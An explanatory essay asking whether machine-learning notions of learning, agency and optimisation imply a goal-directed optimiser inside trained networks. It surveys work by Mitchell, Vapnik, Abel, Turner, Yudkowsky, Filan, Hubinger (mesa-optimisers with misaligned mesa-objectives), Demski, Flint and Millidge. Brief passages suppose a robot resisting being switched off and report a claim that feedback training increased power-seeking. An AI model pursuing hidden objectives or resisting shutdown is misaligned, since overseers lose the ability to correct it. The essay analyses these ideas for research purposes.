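# Do the concepts of learning and optimisation in machine learning presuppose an agent inside the trained network?

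## What do "learning" and "agent" mean in machine learning, and what do they leave open?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Most of the systems now in the news, including chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Researchers describe these systems in words from human and animal life. They say that a network "learns", that the procedure that adjusts its numbers "searches" for a good solution, and that a program that plays chess or steers a robot is an "agent". In AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, writers often move from these words to the stronger claim that a trained network may contain an optimiser with a goal of its own.

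That claim may be true of some networks, but it does not follow from these terms, whose technical meanings imply much less than their everyday ones.

### How training works

Researchers call a model's adjustable numbers parameters, or weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall short on the training data. Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering it. For each parameter, it computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, lists the model and the optimisation algorithm as separate components of a machine learning algorithm, along with a dataset and a cost function (another name for the loss).

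Fitting a straight line shows the procedure. The model is ŷ = wx + b, where x is the input, ŷ is the prediction, and w and b are the two parameters. There are two data points, and the right answer is 1 at x = −1 and 5 at x = 1. The loss is the average of the two squared errors, and both parameters start at zero. The model then predicts 0 for both points, so the errors (prediction minus answer) are −1 and −5, and the loss is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the sum of each error times its x, or (−1)(−1) + (−5)(1) = −4. The slope with respect to b is the sum of the errors, −6. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.25, the first step adds 1 to w and 1.5 to b. The errors are now −0.5 and −2.5 and the slopes are −2 and −3, so the second step adds 0.5 to w and 0.75 to b.

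| | w | b | Prediction at x = −1 (answer 1) | Prediction at x = 1 (answer 5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| After step 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.8125 |

More steps would bring the line ever closer to ŷ = 2x + 3, which passes through both points, but suppose training stops here. The finished model is ŷ = 1.5x + 2.25. Given x = 3, it multiplies once, adds once and returns 6.75. The model doesn't contain the loss, its slopes or the right answers. Only the training process compares better with worse. The model would still return 6.75 if somebody had typed in 1.5 and 2.25 by hand.

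Alignment writers call the training process the base optimiser, and the loss or reward by which it selects parameters the base objective. These terms are useful because they leave open whether the trained model is also an optimiser. A large network has billions of parameters, and the simple functions it applies between multiplications let it represent far more than straight lines. It can carry out many procedures, and search could be one of them. The example therefore shows that successful optimisation can produce a model that does no optimising, but not that trained networks never search. We can't tell what a trained model does from the success of its training alone.

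In reinforcement learning, a system is trained with rewards instead of correct answers. The system receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training changes the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The resulting mapping from observations to actions is called the policy.

### What counts as learning

*Definitions of Machine Learning*, a page from a university course, reproduces a much-quoted definition of learning from a 1997 textbook by Tom Mitchell. Under this definition, a program learns from some experience E if its scores on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improve as it gets more of E. Whoever applies the definition chooses E, T and P. The program need not represent P, which could be a score that only an examiner sees.

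Mitchell's definition of learning covers three simple programs that nobody thinks want anything. The first is a lookup table, which stores each question with its answer and returns the answer when the question recurs. If the task is to multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12, the table gets 30 of the 144 products right after storing 30 and all of them after storing 144, so by Mitchell's definition it has learned to multiply. The second is the nearest-neighbours method, which stores labelled examples and labels a new case by majority vote among the few that resemble it most. It usually makes fewer mistakes with more examples. The third is linear regression, the line-fitting described above, which improves as further points average out the noise in the earlier ones.

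Mitchell's definition also implies that a network stops learning once training ends and its parameters stop changing, although improvement from examples in the network's input complicates this. The system that improved with experience was the network together with the process that altered it. Freezing the parameters after training is the usual practice. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call it "train-then-fix" and trace it through the field's best-known systems, including TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The developers of each system trained a policy at length and then froze it for the matches.

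Statistical learning theory gives a more exact account, under the name of empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes learning through three components. A generator produces inputs x at random, a supervisor attaches an answer y to each, and a learning machine can implement some set of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of the parameters. To learn is to choose from that set the function that best approximates the supervisor's answers. The quantity one would like to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over all the cases the generator might produce:

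R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute it, because the distribution P is unknown. (This P is a probability distribution and has nothing to do with Mitchell's.) So one minimises the average loss on the n training examples instead:

E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

The substitute is safe when the function that does best on the sample also does nearly best on fresh cases. According to Vapnik, this requires E to come close to R for every function in the set at once as the examples accumulate. How fast that happens depends on the capacity of the set, which he measures by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can attach 0s and 1s in every possible combination. For linear decision rules in a space of n dimensions, the VC dimension is n + 1. For a table of 0s and 1s with a thousand cells, it is a thousand, since one can fill the cells in any way. This is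 the formal counterpart of the fact that the filled cells of a table give no information about a cell that no example has filled. These results depend on the number of examples and the capacity of the set, but not on how a function computes its output.

The three plain programs also fit this account. A table that stores the answers it has seen brings the empirical risk to zero, as long as no question came with two different answers. Least-squares regression is one of Vapnik's examples of the principle. For a straight line, training requires no search, because solving two linear equations gives the best w and b.

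Nearest neighbours is harder to classify. Vapnik derives it by changing the problem so that a function is chosen afresh for each new input, rather than once for all inputs. The only candidates are the constants 0 and 1, and the method picks the one that does best on the training examples near the input, which is the majority label among those neighbours. Described this way, the method compares two candidate outputs by a criterion every time it runs, and one could call that a very small internal search. Whether it should count depends on what one means by an optimiser, a word that Hubinger and co-authors defined in 2019 by what goes on inside a system. Either way, the table and the regression line satisfy the same principle without any such search, and one such case is enough to show that the principle does not entail a search inside the finished model.

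In Vapnik's closing example, a five-layer neural network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation to read digits from the US mail made errors on 5.1% of test cases. Other researchers kept the same architecture but used a selection principle that also controls the capacity of the set of functions, and reduced the error rate to 4.1% and then 3.95%. They got a better function by changing the criterion by which training selects one, and did not have to put that criterion into the network.

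### What counts as an agent

Reinforcement learning comes closer to everyday talk of agents, since its systems act and its textbooks refer to goals, but its formal definition of an agent is, if anything, more permissive. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) start from a set of at least two actions and a set of observations. A history is any finite sequence of actions and observations, and an agent is a function λ that maps each history to a probability distribution over the next action. They see no real distinction between an agent and a policy, and they contrast their definition with mechanistic accounts, which specify parts inside the agent.

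The goal is part of the problem statement. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of action and observation, and a performance function adds up the expected rewards. The problem is to find the available agent with the highest performance. Abel and colleagues describe this as the problem an agent designer faces, and they leave open whether the reward function is inside or outside the agent.

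So a table that lists a move for every position in noughts and crosses is an agent. So is a nearest-neighbours program that repeats whatever action a human took in the most similar recorded situation, and so is a linear rule that sets a heater's power from the last temperature reading. A program that always moves left is also an agent, even though it would do badly at most tasks. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that their version of the definition is symmetrical, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every environment into an agent. The room qualifies as much as the heater does, since it maps a history of heater settings to a distribution over temperatures.

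Theorem 3.1 of the 2023 paper shows that any agent's behaviour in any environment can be described as switching among a set of other agents as the history unfolds, and that infinitely many such sets exist for each agent. For example, an agent that moves left and right by turns can be described as switching between "always left" and "always right", and in that sense as searching through the pair. Abel and colleagues treat this implicit search as the behavioural signature of learning, and they define a continual learner as an agent that never stops switching. But they state that they mean only that agents behave as if they search, much as the economist Milton Friedman treated firms as if they maximised profit. Because the description fits every agent, and fits each in infinitely many ways, we cannot infer from it what mechanism produces an agent's behaviour or whether that mechanism involves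 search.

### Dissent within the field

Some reinforcement-learning researchers find this notion of an agent too minimal for their own field. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the field has no canonical mathematical model of an agent, although it has one of an environment. That model is the Markov decision process, which specifies states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and rewards. A popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, is only one instance of the logic that could underlie an agent. Without a canonical model of an agent, they write, researchers struggle to say precisely what separates "model-based" agents from "model-free" ones. That is close to asking which agents contain a world model, so the standard formalism offers little help to anyone who wants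 to know what is inside a trained network.

They also criticise the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. They report a later analysis which found that this is true only for preferences that obey five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a ranking between any two outcomes, which rules out goals that treat, say, happiness and justice as incomparable. The hypothesis is about how a designer can express a goal, so even if it held without exception, it would not follow that a trained system has the goal its designer wrote down.

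They also object to treating learning as a search that ends when a solution is found, and propose that researchers treat it as adaptation without a fixed end. Behdin and colleagues discuss this approach in practice and describe companies that already use it. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to developers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers use the responses to update its policy every hour and a half to two hours. They report 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft uses the outcomes of earlier matches to update how it matches drivers to riders in real time.

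In systems like these, the line between training and running is blurred, and it is less clear what "agent" should cover. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises the updating as a learning rule σ, which maps the history so far to a choice of policy. The agent is then the policies plus the rule that switches between them, and for a neural network that rule could be gradient descent itself. On this reading, a continually trained system does contain an optimiser, in the sense that the base optimiser is still running. But the network that responds to a Cursor user's keystroke is a fixed function until the next version replaces it, and continual training does not show that this function searches.

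Some papers since 2024 have responded to the request for a real account of agents, but none has settled the question. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, begin from four conditions adapted from the philosophical literature: a system with agency has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20°C behaves as if its goal were to call for 20°C, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every possible policy. Whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive is also ambiguous, because it gives different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same input. They acknowledge that the argument is philosophical,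 and they have no formal proof yet. It also leaves room for principled choices of frame, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having beliefs and desires where that helps to predict it. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, depart further from the standard view by disputing that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

The paper on plasticity offers a more exact criterion. Empowerment measures how much a system's outputs influence what it later observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations influence its outputs. Abel and colleagues "speculate" that a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This would exclude the program that always moves left, but not much else. In a draughty house, a heater that switches on at random, but more often the colder the room is, would count as an agent even though it has no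 goal inside it.

### Turner on the word "agent"

In alignment research, Turner argues in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* that calling a trained network an agent assumes what should be investigated. He recommends "policy", which describes what the network does without implying how it does it. A language model such as GPT-4 gives a score to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, and the resulting mapping from text to probabilities is the policy. This mapping could come from internal planning, such as a search three moves deep toward an internally represented number of diamonds. Turner accepts calling that computation agentic once someone has found that the network works that way.

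He adds that researchers called policies "agents" as early as 1995, well before deep learning, so the term cannot have come from a discovery about what gradient descent tends to produce in large networks. People who believe that reinforcement learning creates agents while other training does not may have got that idea from the name.

Turner then looks for evidence that reinforcement learning favours agents, and finds a little. It works on video games and robots, where the tasks seem to call for autonomous action. It can reinforce behaviour that no human could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In many versions, the policy's own behaviour determines its later training data. He considers none of this evidence strong. He gives some weight to the likelihood that animal brains do something similar, and mentions a study, which he only skimmed, that claims training on human feedback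 made language models more inclined to seek power. Although he objects to how people conclude that reinforcement learning favours agents, he leans towards the view that it ties abilities from earlier training together into the pursuit of goals. He also warns that a network without any such training could still seek power.

Turner says that each reader can switch from "agent" to "policy", and that in his experience the switch caused no difficulty in communication. This is his answer to the possible objection that a whole field will not change its vocabulary, and that constant reminders about what "agent" does not mean would be tiresome.

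A reviewer writing beneath Turner's essay thinks Turner has a point but takes it too far. The reviewer proposes that an agent is a system that learns a model of its environment, uses the model to plan toward a goal, and carries out the plan. By that standard, the best candidate in reinforcement learning is the whole algorithm, including training, and the policy is the plan it produces. The trained policy alone would qualify only if it could do reinforcement learning within its own context, which the reviewer calls far from obvious. This view keeps a link between reinforcement learning and agency but places the agent in the training process rather than the trained network, and the reviewer and Turner hold similar views about the network itself.

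### Three questions to keep apart

The fact that a warehouse robot's network is a trained agent does not imply that the network wants to reach the loading bay, because a table of positions and moves could also be a trained agent in every sense the definitions supply.

It may still be true of this particular network. Finding out requires evidence about the network's insides or its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. For example, researchers might look for a representation of the loading bay among the network's internal signals, alter it, and see whether the robot changes course.

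Arguments also differ in whether they need the claim. An engineer may fear that, after the warehouse moves its loading bay, the robot will keep driving to the old spot. That fear requires only a prediction about behaviour, which could be true even if a lookup table controlled the robot. Another engineer fears that the robot will devise new ways to stop the staff from switching it off, which nothing in its training rewarded. That seems to require something in the robot that can devise them, and whether the network searches matters a good deal here.

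## What makes a system an optimiser?

In computer science, an optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that scores them. An optimisation algorithm is a program that finds the best-scoring candidate, or one close to it. Gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm whose candidates are settings of a network's parameters and whose score is the loss. Alignment researchers also want to apply the word "optimiser" to things that nobody built as optimisation algorithms, such as trained networks, plants and people. To do so, they have to decide what the candidates and the score are, and whether the system itself must contain either. Five answers have shaped the discussion. People who hold different answers can agree on every fact about the warehouse robot and still disagree about whether its network is an optimiser.

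### Optimisation as an improbable result

The oldest of the five looks only at results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a process hits. One ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst, counts those that rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred, and compares that number with the total:

bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

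A process that selects the best of 1,024 options has 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each additional bit halves the proportion of options that are at least as good as the one selected.

The number depends on which outcomes we count and how we rank them. For example, a machine that leaves ten light switches all on has produced one of 1,024 possible settings.

| Ranking and background | Share of outcomes at least as good | Bits |
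|---|---|---|
| More switches on is better | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Only the first switch matters | 512 in 1,024 | 1 |
| Fewer switches on is better | 1,024 in 1,024 | 0 |
| More is better, but tape holds five switches on | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| More is better, but a spring leaves each switch on 90% of the time | 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 | 1.5 |

The final state is the same in every row. The last row gives some outcomes more weight than others, which Yudkowsky's measure allows. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this weighting explicit as a default distribution, meaning what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action.

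We aren't given a machine's or an animal's ranking of outcomes, and if we could choose any ranking, any outcome could score highly. Yudkowsky therefore adds a test. Describing the system as an optimiser has to shorten our description of what we observe, even when that description includes the supposed preferences, and there must be no better description that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no point in adding that it wants to. He says that this test is more about the observer's knowledge than about physics. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts and would not need to describe the human as an optimiser.

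A commenter on the essay objects that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce such an outcome only once in 1,024 times. Another commenter objects that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needed. Both objections are fair, and they limit what we can learn about a mechanism from the number of bits.

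### The bottle cap

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gives a practical reason for wanting more than this. He imagines a programmer who uses reinforcement learning to train a controller and doesn't know that the controller chooses actions by a metric of its own, which has so far stayed close to the reward. Ideally, the programmer could discover this by inspecting the algorithm before running it.

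Filan's target is a family of definitions, in which he includes Yudkowsky's. They hold that a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water passes, since without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object. If anyone optimised for keeping the water in, it was the person who designed the cap. (Filan gives Abram Demski, whose own proposal comes below, between half and all of the credit for the example.)

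Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's extra test excludes the cap, because the cap is more simply described as "a rigid object of a certain shape". So he adds a harder case, his liver, which is complicated. Without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower, and it's hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, and much better to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

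In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same definitions also exclude real optimisers. Suppose a chess program wins a game, but a backup program would have taken over and won just as surely if the first had been missing. The first program chose every move by search, even though the win didn't depend on it.

Filan did not have a replacement definition, but he thought one should refer to the algorithm a system runs. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition of that kind that avoids his counterexamples.

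### Search inside the system

The best-known attempt at a definition came a year after the bottle-cap example, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap doesn't meet the definition, and image classifiers generally don't either, although training has optimised them for accuracy. The paper distinguishes the objective a system has been optimised for, which every trained network has, from an objective the system itself optimises for, which a trained network may lack.

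When training produces a network that is an optimiser in this sense, the training process is called the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The criterion the network uses to choose between its outputs is the mesa-objective. This is whatever criterion training happened to find that worked well enough on the training tasks, and no programmer writes it.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to illustrate the possible gap between the two objectives. A system gets a reward for reaching doors, and in training every door is red. Suppose training produces a network that predicts where each route leads and picks one that ends at something red. The base objective is to reach a door, and the mesa-objective is to reach something red. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the network heads for the red objects. Hubinger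 and colleagues would call this network pseudo-aligned. A mesa-optimiser can also be robustly aligned, meaning its objective agrees with the base objective in new conditions too.

An observer who watched the network in many mazes would conclude that it pursues red things. This is its behavioural objective, which the paper defines as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a method for inferring rewards from behaviour) would recover. Another network with only a learned habit of turning towards red could have the same behavioural objective in simple mazes, but it has no mesa-objective, because it never compares routes. Arguably even a brick has the behavioural objective of doing whatever it does, but Hubinger and colleagues call objectives of this kind uninteresting.

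"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "mesa-optimiser" for the whole network, considered as an algorithm that optimises, and warns against taking it to mean a subsystem or a small agent that has emerged inside the network.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their definition. They write that it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimiser, because there is "no general and precise definition" of one and because people can see so little of what happens inside a network. For the same reason, methods that formally verify the properties of programs can't yet check a network for optimisation.

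Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that coherently push the world towards something unsafe, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to do that. They think this assumption is reasonable, but concede in a footnote that it is "unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". If search isn't sufficient, a network could be a mesa-optimiser without pursuing anything consistently. A network could also pursue a dangerous objective without meeting the definition of a mesa-optimiser if search isn't necessary. Some critics think that even humans don't meet that definition. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why training might favour search, but they call their work speculative and say that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

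This imprecision causes trouble even in very small cases. On a literal reading, the nearest-neighbours method is an optimiser because it chooses between two candidate labels by a criterion. So is an image classifier that computes a score for each of a thousand labels and returns the label with the highest score. One can reply that the classifier computes its scores directly from the image and has no separate standard for checking each label. That seems right to me as a matter of emphasis, but the 2019 wording leaves open how many candidates a search needs and what makes a score an objective.

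### Steering without search

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In a selection process, such as gradient descent, the system can try any candidate, learn how good it is and try again, and only the final choice matters. In a control process, it gets only one attempt. Demski's model case is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to adjust its course and flies only one path. We can say that it hits a small target only by comparing that path with others it might have flown, and we have to choose those others ourselves.

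A control process need not represent its goal. An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature, but one could build a regulator from many sensors and switches in which no single part stores the target. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats of this kind. A guided missile may even have a simple world model that tracks its target. If it then works out its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives, it has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it reasons about how to reach an objective within its model. (Demski isn't sure how real missiles work.)

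A chess program involves both selection and control. Playing is a control problem because each move in a real game counts and can't be taken back. The usual program solves this problem by searching through imagined moves, which is selection. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before they use selection for control. He also suspects that a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

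Demski has no formal statement of the distinction between selection and control, and he finds counterexamples to his attempts at one. Good feedback does not separate the two, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later ones does not separate them either. A gambler at a row of slot machines faces the same odds at every pull, but Demski calls this control because every pull costs money. The most promising idea is that selection is offline and only its end result matters, whereas control is online and every step matters, but evolution is a counterexample because it is selection and runs online. He ends by suggesting that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

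*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not refer to search or preferences.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It stores an estimate x and lowers (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2). From x = 1 the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the estimate rises to 1.004. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916, back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But a small negative estimate lies outside the basin and would settle at −1.414, the root the user didn't want.

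By the same definition, a growing tree is an optimising system, because it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off a branch. Bouncing billiard balls are not, since a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap is not one either, because the target states (water in the bottle) are no fewer than the starting states, and a drop that gets out does not tend to return. Flint also says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, is an AI system but not an optimising system.

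These verdicts apply to whole systems, such as the tree with its soil and air. Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part does the optimising, and this is his answer to the puzzle about the liver. Some systems do divide into an optimiser and a thing being optimised, which Flint calls duality. When a robot moves a vase, for example, the robot is the optimiser and the vase is what it optimises. A tiny change to the robot's memory can also give the system a different target, which Flint calls retargetability. Retargetability comes closest to the idea of a goal stored inside, but his definition does not require it.

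This definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree, since a robot that guards the ball's progress could overcome obstacles that gravity can't. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, calls such cases "boring optimization" and notes that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

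### Computing an answer or recalling one

The remaining proposal concerns when the work of optimisation happens. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls optimisation direct if the system works out the best response to each new problem when it meets it. Given a problem x, it looks for the answer y with the lowest loss:

y* = argmin over y of L(x, y)

Amortised optimisation uses a collection of problems xᵢ with good answers yᵢ and fits a function f to them once:

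w* = argmin over w of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

After training, the system answers a new problem by computing f(x, w*). The second formula is the empirical risk minimisation of statistical learning theory, without the division by n. The name "amortised" comes from spreading the computation used in training over many later uses.

To find square roots, a direct method runs a descent like Flint's for each number. An amortised method could instead take two known answers, that the root of 1 is 1 and the root of 4 is 2, and draw a straight line through them, y = (x + 2)/3. For the root of 2, this gives 1.33, fairly close to the correct 1.41, with one addition and one division. For the root of 100, it gives 34, when the answer is 10. The descent would still find 10, given a suitable step size and enough steps.

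A large network generalises far better than a straight line, but Millidge thinks direct and amortised optimisers still differ. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can produce behaviour unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function extends beyond the training data. He therefore expects amortised systems to be safer, but says he is unsure which kind advanced AI will be.

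Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. For example, AlphaGo used learned networks to propose moves and evaluate positions, and a search to choose which move to play. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Millidge's essay, recommends treating the two as ends of a spectrum. In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that has formed inside a function that training was supposed to make amortised.

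### Seven cases

The table applies all five definitions to the same systems. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the bottle cap, plants, classifiers and learning algorithms. Demski covers everything from the cap to the chess program, and Flint covers the cap, a tree, a face recogniser and gradient descent. Most of the other entries apply a definition to a case its authors did not discuss.

| System | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search? | Yudkowsky: improbable result? | Flint: optimising system? | Demski | Millidge |
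|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Not needed; "rigid object" is simpler | No | Neither | Neither |
| Thermostat | No | Some bits, but a mechanical description may do | Yes, with the room | Control | Neither; a fixed rule |
| Plant | No | Many bits, if full growth ranks high | Yes, with soil and air | Control | Neither, though evolution did the work in advance |
| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula | Many bits, if a hit ranks high | Yes, with its target | Control | Neither, if engineers wrote the formula |
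| Chess program with search | Yes | Many bits, if a win ranks high | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Control by means of selection | Direct, or a hybrid |
| Image classifier in use | In general, no | 10 bits for the right label among 1,024 | No | Neither clearly | Amortised |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Many bits, if low loss ranks high | Yes | Selection | Direct, on its own problem |

There is no disagreement about the bottle cap or gradient descent. The plant and the missile are disputed because they reliably produce results that chance would almost never produce, but do so without comparing alternatives. There is reason to call them optimisers if we care about what a system brings about, but reason not to if we want to know whether it could find a new plan in a new situation.

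Some of the disagreement about the image classifier is only about words. Millidge calls it an amortised optimiser and Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't, in general, an optimiser, but they give the same account of how it works. The difference between Flint and Yudkowsky is more substantial. A correct label is an improbable result, so it counts as some bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure. But if someone tampers with the output, nothing moves it back towards the correct label, so the classifier doesn't meet Flint's condition.

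Search doesn't guarantee results either. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that a system searches within its own model of the world and may achieve nothing if the model is wrong. A chess program with a faulty rule for how knights move might lose every game, but it would still be searching, so it would be an optimiser by the 2019 definition.

### How recent texts use the term

Both families of definition were still in use in 2026. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a mathematical map that takes an amount of optimising power, a function assigning values to states of the world, and a prior probability distribution over those states, and returns a new distribution. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's, and a system could fit it without any internal search. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) likewise describes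 the worry about AI takeover in terms of systems that optimise for, or bring about, some target state of affairs.

Later papers often restate the 2019 concept in a stronger form. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, describes mesa-optimisation as learned models becoming internal optimisers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. This description excludes robustly aligned mesa-optimisers, because it makes divergence part of the concept, while Hubinger and colleagues treated it as a possibility. *Institutional AI* also says that three pressures make mesa-optimisation likely in capable systems, whereas Hubinger and colleagues offered hypotheses and called the conditions for it very poorly understood. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, stays closer to the original by defining a mesa-optimiser as a learned optimiser with its own objective, which may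 or may not match the intended one.

*Against Coercion* (2026), which argues for a social contract with AI systems, calls a mesa-optimiser an "algorithmic subsystem" that searches a parameter space. Hubinger and colleagues warned against reading the term as referring to a subsystem. The base optimiser searches a parameter space, whereas a mesa-optimiser typically searches through outputs or plans. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, also departs from the 2019 definition, proposing to detect mesa-optimisers by how close they come to an ideal agent that balances curiosity against control over its surroundings. A chess program that searches for winning moves meets the 2019 definition whether or not it has anything like curiosity.

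None of these restatements includes the warning that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. A reader who knew the idea only from them would think that internal search and the pursuit of a goal are the same thing, but Hubinger and colleagues presented this as an assumption that needed further work.

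## Does behaving like an optimiser imply searching internally?

Observing what a network does is much easier than observing how it does it. If good enough performance guaranteed an internal search, a developer could infer a mesa-optimiser from test results alone. In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He provisionally defined agent-like architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that, according to the model, leads to the goal. Researchers now call this question the agent-structure problem, and the wiki page *Agent-Structure Problem* lists the main attempts to solve it.

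Behaving like an optimiser does not, without further conditions, imply searching internally. *Behavior versus structure*, a web page on the problem, gives the example of x + x and 2x, which always return the same number but compute it differently. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one is running. The difference between behaviour and structure matters because agent-like structure would carry agent-like behaviour over to untested inputs, where it might otherwise stop.

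For the answer to be interesting, we have to define agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture separately and then show how they are connected. If we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the answer would be yes by definition. But we would then have to look inside a system to tell whether it behaved like an agent, so we couldn't use its behaviour to infer its structure.

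### Lookup tables and where they come from

The standard counterexample is a table that lists what to do in every situation. The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational version in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints its next line. The machine could converse as well as a person just by looking up stored lines.

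Such a table would be impossibly large. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera distinguishes only ten situations and the robot acts once a second. If the right action can depend on everything the robot has seen, the table needs a row for each possible sequence of observations. There are 10 sequences after one second, 100 after two and a million after six. After a minute there are 10⁶⁰, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. (Some people claim that language models resemble lookup tables, but they don't mean literal tables of this kind.)

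Block's counterexample needs only a possible machine, so the size of the table doesn't refute it. But the size does raise the question of how anyone could fill in the rows. Garrabrant replies that a giant table may not be a counterexample if the only way to produce one is to use something agent-like. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. The last option covers lucky accidents, because somebody who generates tables at random will eventually produce a good one but has to pick it out from an enormous number of bad ones.

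This version is more plausible but less informative about trained networks. Every trained network has gradient descent in its causal history, and gradient descent is a search by the 2019 definition. If such a search counts as agent-like architecture, the longer conjecture holds for every trained network, even one that contains no search.

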